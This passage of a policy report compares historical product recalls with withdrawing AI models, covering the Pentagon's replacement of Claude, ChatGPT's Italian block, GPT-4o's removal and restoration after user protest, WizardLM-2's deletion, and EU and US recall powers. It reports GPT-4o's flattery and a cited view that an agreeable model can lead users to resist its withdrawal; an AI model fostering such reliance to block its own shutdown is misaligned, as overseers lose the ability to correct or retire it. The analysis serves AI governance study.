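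But the same access let CrowdStrike withdraw its faulty file without asking anyone. An AI developer may well be the first to learn that its model is misaligned, since it tests the model and hears from its other customers. Under NSPM-11, it could stop the model for those customers at once but would need permission to stop it for the military. The rule applies to systems that personnel depend on for their missions, where a misaligned model could also do the most harm.

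This changed nothing for Claude Gov, because Anthropic already had no way to switch it off. A developer can still warn the military and decline to supply new versions. The military can still stop a system itself, and NSPM-11 requires that systems be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action. Nguyen and Horowitz assess the policy separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, takes it to mean that a system must be "severable the moment it goes wrong".

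The military's own switch is an adequate substitute only if commanders learn of the fault, believe the vendor and have another model ready. NSPM-11 should help with the last condition, because it requires agencies to change their purchasing rules so that they can quickly adopt models from several vendors. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. But the memorandum also requires agencies to adopt AI faster, which will make them more dependent on it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, told Just Security that the memorandum was a "study in conflicting impulses", because the government wants as much commercial AI as possible but fears the choices that vendors build into it.

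Getting commanders to believe a vendor may be harder. Part of Michael's case against Anthropic was that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. A vendor with early, uncertain evidence of a fault might reasonably fear that reporting it would count against the company. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no procedure for a vendor that urgently needs permission to disable a system, and no deadline for the government's answer. A classified annex, due within 90 days of the memorandum, may contain both.

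## ChatGPT in Italy, GPT-4o and WizardLM-2

The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude, largely because its staff had built so much around the model. Three shorter cases show other obstacles to withdrawing AI. When OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy in 2023, many Italians looked for ways around the block. When it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested until OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. By the time Microsoft deleted its WizardLM-2 model in April 2024, other people had already downloaded it.

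### Italy's four-week block

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT, which was then four months old. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the regulator's grounds: OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages, and ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. The Garante used an emergency power under EU data protection law to act before finishing its investigation. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself and offered to cooperate.

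Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, set out the regulator's terms for lifting the order. OpenAI had until the end of the month to explain its use of data, let people object to it, and ask users their age, and until September to introduce a system to verify those ages. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT was available again on 28 April. Anthropic had no such list of conditions when the US government forced Fable 5 off the market.

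The Garante was trying to protect personal data, so blocking most Italian users was probably enough. The same block would have been a poor way to deal with a dangerous model, because ChatGPT kept running elsewhere and Italians could still reach it through a VPN.

The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, according to PPC Land. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged infringements, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains.

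### What Italian programmers lost

The block was sudden and affected only one country, which let economists estimate how losing ChatGPT affected its users. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared about 1,800 users in Italy with about 6,400 in Austria and France. They subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy to remove the effect of anything that influenced all three countries alike.

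In the first two working days of the block, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to release software. The difference disappeared after that.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because only about 2.4% of these users published a release (a finished version of a program) on a normal day. The block reduced that by 1.2 percentage points, so about 12 fewer of the roughly 960 Italians in the sample released software each day. The margin of error is also very wide, and the true fall could have been anywhere from about a tenth to nine-tenths. Broader measures of output, such as the number of code changes, did not fall significantly.

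Kreitmeir and Raschky also found signs that people were bypassing the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. On Google's scale of 0 to 100, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on the first working day and about 21 points higher on average over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals users' locations, rose by nearly a tenth. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers released less software because they were busy restoring their access. That is plausible, but the search and Tor data cover all of Italy, so they cannot show what those programmers were doing.

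Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) have since replaced their earlier study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which does not repeat the 50% figure. They added Spain to the comparison and examined more than 36,000 users over four working days before the block and four after it began. They found no significant overall change in output, although Italians resolved fewer of the bugs and tasks listed for their projects. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days of the block. ChatGPT may have been slowing them down with faulty code that they struggled to correct, or simply distracting them.

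Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period in *Beyond Code* and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the four weeks of the block, and estimated that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%. In their data, novices gained the most from having it. They argue that a few days is too short to measure the effect because programmers write, test and revise software over weeks. This makes 6.4% the better estimate for a month without ChatGPT, but the conflicting results for novices suggest that none of these estimates is very reliable.

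The block seems to have hurt other professions too. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023) reports that shares of Italian firms in the industries most exposed to AI did 8.7% worse than similar European shares during the block. Losing such a new tool for a month could hardly have reduced the companies' value that much, so investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules, or something else may have depressed the shares.

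All these estimates concern a new product with close substitutes. Programmers in Italy, for example, could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which it called its most advanced model, and most users immediately lost access to GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

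In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that used the #Keep4o hashtag between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public, so the figures describe the protest, not ChatGPT users in general.

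The work-related complaints resembled those at the Pentagon. People had learned GPT-4o's quirks and built their routines around it, and some thought GPT-5 was less creative. More time or a better replacement can solve such problems.

Users' attachment to a model is harder to deal with. One user called the assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and asked to have the earlier model back. Another user said, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." These users valued their relationship with a particular assistant and did not want a more capable one.

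When companion apps have closed, some people have tried to recreate their companion on another service. Lai found few #keep4o posts about this, and thinks this is because users saw the companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. Wu, who used an AI model to sort a much larger set of posts, likewise found that only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives. If users find no alternative acceptable, their only remedy is to get the company to reverse its decision.

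The way OpenAI removed GPT-4o may have made the protest worse. Lai found 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", and roughly half also complained about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. The sample is small, but it suggests that some people objected to having no choice as well as to losing the model.

Unlike car owners in the Takata airbag inflator recall, users can also oppose withdrawing a model because they are attached to the trait that makes it worth withdrawing. GPT-4o tended to please people, and OpenAI had already rolled back one version in April 2025 because it flattered them too much. Wu notes that OpenAI presented GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. Some users wanted to keep GPT-4o because of that reliance.

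*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers users' attachment to a model a safety concern in itself, because a model that responds well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen even if the model has no wish to survive, since training it to be agreeable may be enough.

### Why the second removal held

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so despite a larger protest than the previous August. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that daily posting peaked around the February retirement, above its August level.

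OpenAI (2026) says it withdrew GPT-4o because most users had moved on. It reports that some subscribers had asked for more time to adapt their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI then changed the personality of its next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. By January, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

That figure probably understates how many people cared. If it counts everyone who used ChatGPT, it includes the many free users who could not choose GPT-4o, so the share among subscribers must have been higher. Even a tenth of a per cent is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, which is enough for a loud campaign but few enough that OpenAI could lose them without serious harm.

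OpenAI had also limited users' access to GPT-4o before retiring it. Wu reports that, by late September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. The people most attached to GPT-4o may therefore have been losing access to it during such conversations for months.

Some users still had a fallback. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that GPT-4o stayed available through the company's API, the service that lets developers build its models into their own software. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, describes people preparing their own replacements. But the API was an imperfect substitute. According to Wu, on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's, and the newest fixed version left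 there was from November 2024.

Nobody has measured how much each of these changes mattered, but the delay probably mattered most. In August, OpenAI removed ChatGPT's default model. By February, GPT-4o was an older option that few users selected, and the newer models had gained some of its warmth.

A developer could not safely wait like this if the model were dangerous. The restoration kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months, even though OpenAI thought its successor handled emotional reliance better. Wu records that in November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. This was one employee's opinion. OpenAI might well have resisted the protests if it had found a more serious danger, but it gave way in August over a model that it had some safety reasons to replace.

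### The deletion of WizardLM-2

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o and remove it again because it controlled the weights. Microsoft gave up that control on 15 April 2024, when its researchers in Beijing published the weights of WizardLM-2. Within hours, they deleted the model from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The team said it had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test, according to Android Authority.

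Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board was already supposed to approve every model before publication and test whether it could do harmful things such as create violent content, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The researchers said they had not released a model for months and were unfamiliar with the new process.

404 Media reported that several people who had downloaded WizardLM-2 before the deletion uploaded it again to the same two sites. The hosting company OctoAI was already running it for the public under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". That name was accurate, because WizardLM-2 was a modified version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, but anyone searching for copies of "WizardLM" would have missed it.

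### Why nobody can recall published weights

CrowdStrike could send its customers a corrected file because their computers regularly connected to the company's servers. A downloaded model can run without connecting to its developer's servers, so even if the developer publishes a safer version, people who prefer the old one can keep using it.

There is also no register of copies. Someone with a copy of WizardLM-2 can rename it, modify it or pass it on without leaving a record that Microsoft could check.

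A model file also does not wear out with time as long as someone keeps copying it to working disks, and each copy is as good as the original. By contrast, old cars are scrapped, and even CFC-11 slowly breaks down in the atmosphere.

Even a very high completion rate would therefore not be enough. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model, and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that all of them delete it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten copies would remain. A recall that left only 1% of dangerous airbags on the road would remove almost all of the risk, but one remaining copy of a model is enough for someone to upload it again for everybody.

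### What a takedown can still achieve

Even so, hosting sites can make a model much less convenient to use. The largest version of WizardLM-2 has 141 billion parameters, which take up 282 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than ten times the memory of a high-end consumer graphics card in 2024. Users can compress the model to about a quarter of that size, usually with some loss of quality, but it is still too large for most home computers.

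Most people would therefore need a hosting company to run it for them. These companies are few enough that they can be found, and their reputations and legal obligations give them reasons to cooperate. Removing the public download pages would also make copies harder to find and trust, since a file from a stranger may have been altered. Many casual users would probably choose another model.

A takedown would do much less to stop a criminal group or a government that had already saved the weights and had its own computers, so it is better suited to a fault that might harm ordinary users, such as toxic output, than to a capability that a few people could deliberately misuse.

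The withdrawal of WizardLM-2 does not show how many copies a determined takedown could remove. Microsoft seems to have deleted only its own postings, while other people's copies remained on the same sites. Microsoft had not found the model to be dangerous, so the sites' operators had little reason to search for every copy.

### How close open models are to the strongest

The consequences of an irreversible release depend on what the model can do. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest hosted models available to the public. These open-weight models include Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November.

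When a government withdraws a hosted model because of a dangerous capability, the benefit is limited because an open model may have the same capability within months. The open model's developer can avoid releasing that capability only by testing the model before publication and keeping the weights private if the results are bad.

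## Which conditions made withdrawal feasible

A withdrawal has three stages: deciding to withdraw a product, stopping new supply, and removing what is already in use. CrowdStrike decided to withdraw its faulty file and stopped sending it within 78 minutes, but its customers needed about ten days to clear it from their computers. Governments took 13 years after the first scientific warning to agree on limits for CFCs. Rich countries then ended nearly all production within nine years, but much of the gas will stay in the air for decades.

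In the table, "evidence to order" is the time from the first strong sign of trouble to the decision that covered the whole product. "Near-completion" means roughly nine in ten units were safe, replaced or out of use.

| Case | Who could order it | Units, and could anyone find them? | Substitute at the time | Harm at the time | Who paid | Evidence to order | Order to near-completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
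| Boeing 737 MAX | National regulators | 387, all registered | Older 737s, but no safe earlier software | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Mostly Boeing | 4½ months from the first crash | Days to stop flights, 20 months to approve the US repair |
| Airbus A320 | Airbus and regulators | About 6,000, all registered | Previous software | One incident, no deaths | Largely airlines | 4 weeks | 3 days |
| Takata airbags (US) | NHTSA, but it could not compel owners | 67 million, mostly in private cars | New inflators, scarce for years | Deaths traced to the part | Carmakers and Takata | 7 years from the first recall | About 10 years, with 6 million left |
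| Leaded petrol, US, 1925 | Only the maker, voluntarily | Fuel, burned within weeks | Plain petrol, alcohol blends | Workers' deaths, no proof of harm to the public | The maker, briefly | 6–7 months from the New Jersey deaths | Sales stopped, then resumed in 1926 |
| Leaded petrol, US, 1973–96 | EPA | Fuel, burned within weeks | Unleaded, slightly dearer | Statistical | Refiners and drivers | 8 years from Patterson's 1965 work, 48 from the 1925 warnings | 13 years to the 0.10-gram limit, 23 to the ban |
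| Leaded aviation fuel (US) | Federal agencies and Congress | Fuel, sold at known airports | Rival fuels, none accepted everywhere | Statistical | Undecided | No national ban yet | Target of 2030 |
| CFCs | Treaty members | Few producers, but gas in countless appliances | Cheap for sprays, slow for cooling | Predicted, then a large ozone loss | Producers, users and rich countries | 13 years from the 1974 warning, 2 from the ozone hole | 9 years for production in rich countries, 23 in poorer ones |
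| CrowdStrike file | CrowdStrike | About 8.5 million computers | Corrected file | Obvious within minutes | Mostly customers | 78 minutes | About 10 days |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, through Anthropic | Hosted centrally | Older and rival models | A disputed bypass | Anthropic and customers | About a day after officials heard | Under 5 hours |
| Claude in the US military | President and Pentagon | Classified networks, plus workflows built around the model | Rival models, not yet in place | No dangerous fault found | Pentagon and Anthropic | Not applicable | 6 months to 90%, 7 to finish |
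| ChatGPT in Italy | Data protection authority | Hosted centrally | Other AI tools | Alleged privacy breaches | OpenAI and Italian users | At most 4 months | Days, though VPNs got round it |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Hosted centrally | GPT-5, which some users rejected | Flattery and emotional reliance | Attached users | About 3 months from the April 2025 rollback | Immediate but soon reversed, final 6 months later |
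| WizardLM-2 | Microsoft, for its own postings | Unknown number of downloads | Other open models | A missed test | Microsoft, very little | Hours | Never |

Choosing a date from which to measure the delay involves judgement. For CFCs, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the signal for action to 1974 but acknowledges that people may have missed earlier clues. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, count 50 to 70 years between Yandell Henderson's warning in 1925 and the phase-outs in the United States and Europe. The US delay is far shorter if counted from Clair Patterson's work in 1965.

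### Where each withdrawal was slow

Deciding to withdraw a technology took longest, relative to the other stages, when the harm was spread thinly over many people. Leaded petrol is the extreme case. The decision on Takata's airbags was also slow, with seven years of piecemeal recalls before NHTSA issued its order.

Even after governments decided to phase out leaded petrol and CFCs, supply was slow to stop because refineries and refrigerator makers needed time to change. A national limit can also push supply to other countries. As American drivers switched to unleaded, US refiners exported leaded petrol until 1996, according to Probe International's *The Leaded Gasoline Case Study* (2011), so the American phase-out was somewhat less complete than it looks.

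Removal was the slow stage in withdrawing Takata's airbags, the CrowdStrike file and Claude in the military, and it may never be complete for WizardLM-2. Fiat Chrysler's dealers had replaced more than 6.6 million Takata inflators by February 2026, according to NHTSA's *FCA Issues “Do Not Drive” Warning*, but other cars remained unrepaired even though the repair was free.

How long a unit lasts strongly affects whether withdrawal is feasible. Petrol is used up within weeks, whereas an airbag lasts as long as its car and a model file can outlast both. Even so, lead from petrol remains in soil and dust, according to the BBC's *The environmental disasters we've almost fixed*.

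### Control at one point

Anthropic, CrowdStrike and Microsoft each controlled the supply of their product, so they could stop supplying it within hours. Only Anthropic could also end use of its product that quickly, because doing so depended on controlling the units already in use.

A single point of control is not necessary either. Airbus could not change the software on airlines' aircraft itself, and it did not know in real time which version each aircraft was running, according to Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025). Its first alert lacked the serial numbers of the affected jets, so airlines spent about a day working out which ones needed the change. At least one large airline had too few of the devices that load the software. The airlines still corrected nearly all the aircraft in three days, because they had trained engineers and could not legally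 fly passengers on uncorrected aircraft.

The Pentagon had a strict chain of command, but withdrawing Claude still took seven months because the work that depended on it had to be rebuilt.

### Earlier versions and substitutes

The two airliner cases are the best evidence that having a known good earlier version to return to can shorten a fix from months to days, since the A320 had one and the MAX did not. Boeing's new design also had to address seven safety issues that, by the FAA's count, had played a role in the crashes.

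A later grounding falls between the two. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. The grounding lasted 20 days. Airlines had to inspect and secure existing parts, but Boeing did not have to design a new system.

Takata had no safe earlier inflator that would fit the affected cars. In November 2014, when dealers had repaired only about 6% of those cars, Nissan said that getting inflators from other suppliers was "not feasible" because the parts would need re-engineering and validation (Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014)). A year later, three of Takata's rivals were making most of the inflators in its replacement kits. Nissan was reasonable to expect no help from other suppliers within the next few months, but they were able to help given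 more time.

An earlier version of a technology also becomes harder to return to over time. Unleaded petrol was an easy fallback in 1925 but not in the 1970s, because by then carmakers had designed their engines for leaded petrol.

Permanently withdrawing a product requires a substitute that users will accept indefinitely. Manufacturers stopped using CFCs in spray cans long before they stopped using them in asthma inhalers, although CFCs depleted ozone in the same way in both uses. OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT only after newer models had gained some of its warmth.

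A substitute need not be ready when governments decide to withdraw a technology. Evaluations of the CFC phase-out found that it went faster and cost less than negotiators had expected, according to GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*. Opponents of the US limit on lead in petrol similarly overestimated how many refineries would close. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, which compares dozens of environmental hazards, argues that the artificially low prices of CFCs and of lead in petrol held back substitutes. If so, cost estimates made before governments set a deadline will tend to be too high.

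### Deaths, statistics and earlier disasters

Deaths that people can trace to a product usually speed up a decision on withdrawing it. Harm that builds slowly and shows up mainly in statistics leaves more room for doubt, and interest can lapse. When models in the early 1980s predicted less ozone loss, the press lost interest and the EPA called the link with CFCs "highly controversial", according to lecture slides from TU Delft (2010).

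The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether an aircraft will be grounded. Regulators left the MAX flying after its first crash killed 189 people. The A320 incident killed nobody and caused 15 reported injuries, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025). Yet Airbus acted shortly after it suspected a link with solar radiation, which Dawn's sources described as possible but unproven. It seems to matter more whether decision-makers have a cause in mind that they can act on, and what they stand to lose by acting.

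A disaster may speed up the next withdrawal more than its own. Industry executives told Dawn that Airbus's response reflected changes since the MAX crisis. Something similar has happened with airbags. In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles with a type of Takata inflator that contains a drying agent. No such inflator had ruptured in the recalled vehicles, but tests and simulations had found early signs that the propellant was breaking down (Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026)). The carmakers decided much earlier than they had with the older inflators, but repairs did not speed up as much because Toyota did not expect replacement parts until early 2027.

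### Producers' interests and existing powers

The cases of CFCs and lead suggest that producers accept withdrawal more readily when they can sell the replacement. DuPont switched sides on CFCs, while the Ethyl Corporation long resisted action on lead. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, argues that substitutes made political action easier because governments could justify it by economic benefits and needed less scientific certainty.

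The treaty that covered CFCs worked much less smoothly for the pesticide methyl bromide, where industry expected to lose from a ban. Producers and American farm businesses opposed the ban, experts disagreed about whether the alternatives would work, and the United States pushed for exemptions to protect its share of the market.

The feasibility of withdrawal also depends on who compensates users. The 737 MAX grounding cost Boeing $8.6 billion in compensation to customers whose aircraft could not fly, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Boeing’s 737 Max debacle could be the most expensive corporate blunder ever*. Airlines that expected compensation probably had less reason to press for the aircraft's early return.

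Existing legal powers let officials act quickly once they decide to. The FAA grounded the MAX on the afternoon it made the decision, whereas the Surgeon General of 1925 had no power to ban leaded petrol, and governments had to negotiate a treaty before they could limit CFCs worldwide. But the FAA could have grounded the MAX at any time in the four and a half months after the first crash. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had gone more than a decade without updating its guidance on assessing risk after accidents, and told it to document how it makes urgent decisions such as groundings (HSToday).

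A regulator's power also has to cover whichever stage of the recall is slow. In the Takata airbag recall, NHTSA had no power over car owners, but Australia's registration ban applied to them, and owners there had nearly all the airbags replaced.

### Two cases that count against optimism

In 1925, most conditions favoured withdrawing leaded petrol. The only seller had already suspended sales, few cars needed the fuel, and alcohol could also prevent knocking. In Needleman and Gee's chapter, the historian Bill Kovarik describes how Thomas Midgley promoted alcohol blends in 1921 by driving from Dayton to Indianapolis on a 30% alcohol blend. Once General Motors had invested in lead, Midgley and his boss, Charles Kettering, denied that any alternative existed.

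The Surgeon General had planned to spend two or three days discussing alternatives to leaded petrol, but his conference ended in less than seven hours without discussing them. A few days earlier, the Commerce Department had printed but not released a report showing that about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used other anti-knock additives, mostly alcohol. One member of the committee that then studied leaded petrol recommended continuing the search for alternatives, but the final report left this out.

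Alcohol was a workable but imperfect substitute for lead in petrol. Midgley said that making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, and an alcohol blend sold in the 1930s cost dealers an extra penny to handle. But in 1933 tests, a 20% blend performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol. Even if alcohol had proved too expensive, drivers could have used plain petrol in lower-compression engines for longer. The withdrawal failed because the manufacturer could end it whenever it chose, and because the public health experts had to prove harm with two years of evidence.

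Leaded aviation fuel counts against optimism for nearly the opposite reason. Scientists have known for decades that lead is harmful, and the EPA formally concluded in October 2023 that lead from piston aircraft endangers public health (Aero Corner's *The FAA Just Set a Date to End Leaded Fuel*). Regulators can also copy the successful phase-out of leaded petrol. Yet airports still sell the fuel, and AIN (2026) reports that the FAA has indicated its target dates of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska, may slip.

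Leaded aviation gasoline does not yet have a substitute that everyone accepts. Pilots are used to buying the same approved fuel wherever they land, and General Aviation News (2026) argues that any replacement needs a common specification that all manufacturers will support. Several fuels are competing to become that replacement, and the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) raises possible safety concerns about mixing two of them. Having several partial substitutes may therefore slow a withdrawal, because an airport that buys a tank for one fuel risks seeing another become the standard.

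### Ranking the conditions

An accepted substitute is arguably the most important condition for permanent withdrawal. Leaded petrol after 1973, CFCs, Claude in the military and GPT-4o all had one before their withdrawal was nearly complete. Leaded aviation fuel, which has no accepted substitute, is still sold. For a temporary withdrawal, an earlier version known to work serves the same purpose faster.

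The next condition is the ability to reach units already in use. Without it, millions of dangerous airbags can remain on the road, or an AI model can remain in circulation indefinitely, even after supply stops. This ability matters less for products that people use up quickly.

Clear, attributable harm is the third most important condition. It can bring a decision to withdraw forward by decades, but it did little to get the last Takata airbags replaced. Existing legal powers rank just behind it because officials may hesitate to use them. Still, the 1925 suspension of leaded gasoline sales shows how fragile a withdrawal is when only the producer can enforce it. Producers' support is valuable, but it depends largely on whether they have a substitute to sell.

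Control at a single point ranks last among the conditions that made withdrawal feasible, although it is what people usually have in mind when they say someone could just switch a system off. It mainly helps stop supply faster, and stopping supply was seldom the longest stage in the cases where one company had that control.

### Selection bias in the precedents

This ranking rests on 13 cases, and the conditions often occur together. Leaded petrol combined slow, statistical harm with a hostile producer and weak regulators, so we can't tell from its history how much each contributed. Comparisons between otherwise similar cases, such as the two airliners, or leaded fuel in cars and in aircraft, are more informative.

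A more serious problem is that most of these products became precedents because someone withdrew them. Including asbestos would make the record look worse, since the European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning about it to 1898 and Britain did not ban it completely until 1999. Products whose harm nobody has recognised cannot be included. The cases can therefore show how withdrawals usually proceed once they begin, but not how likely a dangerous product is to be withdrawn.

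These precedents also omit needless withdrawals. The European Environment Agency reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only four. This suggests that critics of precaution have often chosen poor examples, but it does not measure how often precautionary action is mistaken, because the 88 cases were not a random sample of such actions.

Several of the fastest withdrawals were temporary or amounted to repairs, and people then went back to using the product. Even after the permanent withdrawals, people could still drive, cool food and use chatbots. None of the cases tests whether a society would give up a useful capability altogether because every way of providing it was dangerous.

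## Legal powers and preparations for withdrawing AI

European Union law lets regulators order an AI model off the market. The United States has no such law, although three proposals in Congress in December 2026 would create one. The Commerce Department used export controls to much the same effect when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Lawmakers and developers have done much less to prepare for customers having to work without a withdrawn model.

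### Russell's proposal for involuntary recall

In July 2023 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a Senate subcommittee that AI systems which broke certain rules should face compulsory recall. The rules would cover conduct ranging from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons, according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). A company could not put its system back on the market until it had shown that the system would never break the rule again. Russell also wanted a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves.

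Russell was mainly interested in the incentive that the possibility of a recall would give companies. He estimated investment in start-ups working towards human-level AI at about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation. No public agency could match that with safety research, but a company that a recall could put out of business would spend its own money on understanding its systems.

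Dario Amodei of Anthropic, another witness, agreed that regulators needed some way to recall a model, because a model would sometimes pass tests and later prove unsafe. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, was more sceptical. When he was a state attorney general, he had seen many consumers ignore recalls, as Takata owners did. Ignored recalls would not matter for a hosted model, since its users don't have to do anything, but they would matter a great deal for an open-weight model. Amodei said that once a developer has released a model this way, "it is entirely out of your hands", according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*.

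The proposal's weak point is its standard for returning to the market, because no developer could show that a language model will never defame anyone. Russell expected this objection and replied that difficulty was no excuse. But applying his rule literally in 2023 would probably have required regulators to remove every major chatbot, and they might well have looked for reasons not to do so. The threat of recall only changes what companies do if they believe regulators will carry it out.

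### The EU's power over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines "withdrawal" more narrowly than usual, as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. For systems that organisations already use, the act uses the term "recall", which covers returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it.

National authorities can order either measure for an AI system that presents a risk and breaks the act, and can give the company at most 15 working days to comply. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

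The Commission's power to enforce these rules took effect in August 2026. In November 2025 it had proposed amendments, mainly to delay the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The amendments did not change its power to have a general-purpose model withdrawn.

The act is less well suited to dangers that appear after release. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that it presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk", and so imposes stricter duties. But a finished model can become more capable when users let it compute for longer on each question or build it into software that acts on its own. The Commission can still designate models below the threshold, so the gap is only in the automatic trigger.

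Open-weight models pose a more basic problem, because a provider could obey an order to withdraw one but not an order to recall the copies. The act defines recall for AI systems but has no separate definition for models.

### California's full-shutdown clause

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to prepare for a shutdown before training any AI model at a cost of more than $100 million. They would have needed the ability to shut the model down promptly and fully, and a written safety plan describing when they would do so. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off customers who were training or running such models.

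Unusually, the bill addressed the harm that a shutdown could itself cause by requiring developers to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. That is a much weaker duty than making sure a hospital or power company has a fallback. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so it did not cover weights that other people had downloaded.

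Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills focused on transparency, partly because SB 1047 was so controversial. One of them, California's SB 53, became law in September 2025 and requires large developers to report serious safety incidents. Russell had told the Senate that such reporting had to come before any recall, but California still has no provision for recalls.

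### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Of the US proposals, the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed recall procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, the core of a longer discussion draft became a bill in only seven weeks.

Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an emergency withdrawal would work like this:

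1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order. The developer gets a chance to correct the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, and has to show that there is adequate evidence for the order.
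3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order that sets out the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but needs a new finding each time.

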